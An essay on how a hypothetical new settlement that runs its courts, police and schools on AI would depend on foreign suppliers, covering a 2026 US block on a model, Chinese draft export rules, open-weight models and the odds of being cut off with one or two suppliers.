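The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The government may do so again. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps together amount to licensing. In August the administration finalised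 a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. One question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions* is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign settlement would need to know this before relying on an American company's AI for policing.

If a settlement's courts and police had run on Fable 5, they would have shut down or switched to an older model for nearly three weeks from that Friday. Even a settlement of only Americans would have been affected, although the order was not aimed at them. When Spanish America lost its king in 1808, most of his officials were still in their posts, but a settlement that relied on AI officials could lose them along with their supplier.

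Founders could reduce this risk by running their own copy of a model. On Mars they would have to, because the radio delay would make a model on Earth useless in an emergency. They would need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit American export-control law better than remote access does, so the US government might find it easier to stop a company from sending a copy abroad than to stop foreigners from using a model over the internet.

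China's draft rules of October 2026 make a similar distinction. AsiaOne reports that they would control exports of 23 AI technologies and cover models deployed overseas that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would ban some exports outright, including AI models trained on what it calls Chinese core data (Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026)). A settlement might therefore be able to rent a restricted Chinese model but not own a copy, which would leave it dependent on the supplier. Renting might also become harder. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

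| How the settlement gets its AI | What outsiders could still do |
|---|---|
| Uses a model hosted abroad | Cut it off within hours, or change how it behaves |
| Runs a licensed copy | Refuse updates, repairs and later versions |
| Runs a model whose weights anyone can download | Stop publishing better ones |
| Trains its own model | Refuse to sell chips |

Downloadable models are the best answer to the worry about suppliers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, and China's draft exempts technology that is already public. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially downloadable ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. A settlement with its own computers could keep such a model for as long as the hardware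 lasted.

But the model would still have learned its values from the company that trained it. The founders could retrain it, despite the difficulties with current methods, or accept the company as a sort of co-founder. Later versions might also answer moral questions differently. If the settlement's AI teachers ran on them, its schools could start teaching something new even if no resident had changed their mind. The founders could refuse the new versions, but they would then keep any flaws in the old one while outsiders' AI improved. AI officials whose values never changed would do little to protect the settlement from outsiders with much better AI.

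After the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that it is "never a good idea to have one option". A second supplier would make a settlement less likely to be cut off completely. If a supplier has a 2 per cent chance of cutting the settlement off in any year, the chance that it never does so in 50 years is only about 36 per cent. With two such suppliers deciding independently, the chance that they never both cut it off in the same year is about 98 per cent over the same period. But governments may act together. The United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, and a settlement that alarmed one of them could well alarm the other. Two suppliers would also mean two sets of trained-in values, so the settlement's AI judges might disagree about what the founders wanted.

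If the founders lost every supplier, their order might still last for years on old models and stored chips. But as the machines failed, the founders would again need people for teaching, guarding and repairs, and those people could refuse.
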